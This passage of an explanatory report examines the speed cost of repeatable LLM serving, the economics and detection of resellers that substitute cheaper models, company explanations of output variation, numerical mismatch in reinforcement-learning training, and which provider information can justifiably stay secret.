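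Gond and colleagues measured the deterministic mode of the serving program SGLang, which produced 24% to 36% fewer tokens per second when all the requests were available from the start. With 30% fewer tokens per second, a provider would need about 43% more GPUs for the same traffic. The loss was larger when a single request in a batch needed a repeatable answer, because SGLang then ran the whole batch with the slower routines:

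| Requests in the batch | Tokens per second |
|---|---|
| 10 ordinary | 845 |
| 11 ordinary | 931 |
| 10 ordinary and one repeatable, with SGLang | 415 |
| 10 ordinary and one repeatable, with LLM-42 | 911 |

Gond and colleagues' system, LLM-42, first generates tokens with the fast routines. At intervals it recomputes the latest tokens of the repeatable requests in a group of fixed size, so the additions always happen in the same order. If the tokens match, the server releases them to the customer. If one differs, the server keeps everything before it, replaces it with the recomputed token and continues from there. The check takes little compute because the model can process many existing tokens in one pass but has to generate new ones one at a time.

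More than half of the requests needed no correction. In the tests where all requests were available from the start, the server regenerated at most 11% of the tokens, even when every request had to be repeatable.

The prototype can't reuse stored computation from earlier turns of a conversation, and it doesn't work with small models that draft tokens for a large one. Both techniques are common ways to cut costs, so a commercial provider that had to give them up would lose more than the 2% in the table. Gond and colleagues also measured speed only on an 8-billion-parameter model.

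The evidence for a gain in speed is therefore strong, although better software is shrinking that gain. But speed justifies only the numerical noise, because a provider saves no computation by keeping its default temperature or model version secret.

### Cheaper models under expensive names

Substitution saves money in proportion to the share of requests that the host switches:

saving = share switched × (1 − cost of the substitute ÷ cost of the named model)

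If a host sends 10% of its requests to a model that costs a fifth as much to run, it saves 8% of its serving costs (0.10 × 0.80). If serving takes up 60 cents of every dollar of revenue, the host's profit rises from 40 to 44.8 cents, or by 12%.

The substitute models that save a provider the most money are often the easiest to detect. An older model of the same size can be very hard to tell from the named one, but it costs about as much to run. Quantized copies of the named model are an exception, since they are cheaper to run and often pass tests that examine only the output text.

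*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence that some sellers do not deliver what they advertise. The researchers studied resellers that offer models such as GPT-5 in countries where the developers don't sell them, and that don't document where the answers come from. They found 17 such services in the code of 187 academic papers, 116 of which had been accepted by peer-reviewed conferences or journals. Individuals without a verifiable identity ran 15 of the services, and four services had closed by the time the researchers wrote up their results.

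The researchers tested eight models at each of three services by sending prepared questions and comparing the answers with those of known models. At 11 of the 24 endpoints, the answers most resembled a model other than the one advertised. In a trial on known models, this method falsely flagged 3% of honest endpoints, a rate that would produce fewer than one false alarm among 24 on average.

However, a mismatch does not always mean a cheaper model. In two of the 11 cases, the answers most resembled those of a more expensive model, GPT-4o instead of GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 instead of GPT-5-mini. At two services, the answers from "GPT-5" most resembled those of GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model. But these services' "GPT-5" scored only two to eight points below the official GPT-5 on the AIME 2025 mathematics test, which is very unlikely for such a small model. The method seems better at detecting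 a difference than at identifying the model.

The evidence against one service's GPT-4o-mini is stronger. Its answers resembled those of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, and its results on AIME 2025 fell sharply. The service charged 9% more than OpenAI. Across all 24 endpoints, price did not predict how much accuracy customers lost.

The largest drop in accuracy occurred without any apparent change of model. Google's own endpoint for Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 83.8% of a set of medical exam questions correctly, but all three resellers scored about 37%. Their answers still resembled those of Gemini 2.5 Flash, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that the resellers had reduced or switched off the model's reasoning. That would cut their costs, and the service could still pass a test of the model's identity.

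### Variation as an explanation for bad results

Companies have also used variation to explain embarrassing results. OpenAI has called the copying of news articles "a rare bug", Google pointed out in Munich that its false overviews had since changed, and Anthropic answered accusations of sabotage by saying Claude sometimes makes mistakes.

Such an explanation can be sound, as the small number of verbatim copies in OpenAI's logs suggests. None of the statements is evidence that a company keeps its answers variable to have an excuse. Speed and more varied writing are sufficient reasons for the variation.

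An incentive to cheat is not proof of cheating. Artola Velasco and colleagues acknowledge that false token counts would breach a provider's terms and endanger its reputation, but they note that companies in other industries have taken such risks, such as carmakers that falsified emissions data. These precedents justify checking bills, but they are not evidence that any AI provider has cheated. A switched model can also have an innocent cause, and *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) lists misconfiguration alongside cost control and misrepresentation.

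The reseller study's findings do not cover the leading developers. Zhang and colleagues used the developers' own endpoints as the baseline, so their method could not have revealed substitution there. They also limit their findings on model identity to the three services they tested, and write that the findings do not establish what the operators intended. An anonymous reseller can close and reopen under another name, whereas a large developer has contracts, a reputation and many employees who might expose a fraud. None of these studies found a leading developer inflating token counts or secretly using a cheaper model to save money.

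### What providers lose

Being hard to check harms honest providers. Variable answers slow down debugging, as Anthropic found in 2025, and Gond and colleagues list debugging among the main uses of repeatable serving. False accusations are also hard to refute. Any of the seven services that Chen and colleagues flagged could be innocent, but it would struggle to prove it without opening its systems to someone its customers trust.

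Distrust can also drive honest hosts out of business. Suppose buyers would pay $10 for a faithful copy of a model and $6 for a degraded one, but can't tell them apart. If half of the hosts sell degraded copies, a sensible buyer will pay no more than $8. An honest host with costs of $9 then has to close or lower its quality, which reduces the average quality on the market further. Economists call this a market for lemons, after the American slang for bad used cars. Zhang and colleagues see the conditions for it among resellers, where the operator knows which model is running but the customer sees only a name and a price.

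Numerical noise also causes problems in training. In reinforcement learning, a model generates answers, a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. Developers often use fast serving software to generate the answers and separate software for training. If the two round numbers differently, the training software computes slightly different probabilities for the same tokens, as though another model had generated them.

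Thinking Machines trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems in three ways. Without any correction for the mismatch between the training and serving software, the model's scores collapsed partway through. A standard correction prevented this by weighting each token by its probability in the training software divided by its probability in the serving software, so a token with probabilities of 49% and 50% gets a weight of 0.98. When the researchers made both computations identical, training went smoothly without the correction.

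This loss gives developers a reason to build repeatable software, but not necessarily to offer it to customers. They can use it for training and internal tests while serving the public with the faster routines. Customers would probably have to pay for a repeatable mode or insist on one in their contracts.

### When secrecy is justified

Providers have good reasons to keep some information from the public. Hoque and colleagues name three risks of publishing a model's full reasoning. Competitors could use it to train similar models, attackers could use it to get round safety measures, and it could reveal private information about users. Token probabilities also help competitors to copy a model. But these reasons don't apply equally to everything providers withhold, and sometimes a less revealing disclosure would be enough:

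| Information | Main reason to withhold it | What the provider could offer instead |
|---|---|---|
| Full hidden reasoning | Copying, attacks and privacy | A token count that a trusted auditor has checked |
| Token probabilities | Copying | Access for an auditor under a confidentiality agreement |
| Details of safeguards | Attacks | A statement of which safeguards were active and when |
| Other customers' requests in the batch | Privacy | Repeatable routines, which make the batch irrelevant |
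| Model version, number format and default temperature | Competitors learn a little about costs and methods | Full publication |

The case for secrecy is weakest in the last row. A competitor can't rebuild a model from its version number or default temperature, but an auditor who knows them can rule out many innocent explanations for a strange result. Providers can also safely publish the dates of changes, as OpenAI has in effect done with its system fingerprint.
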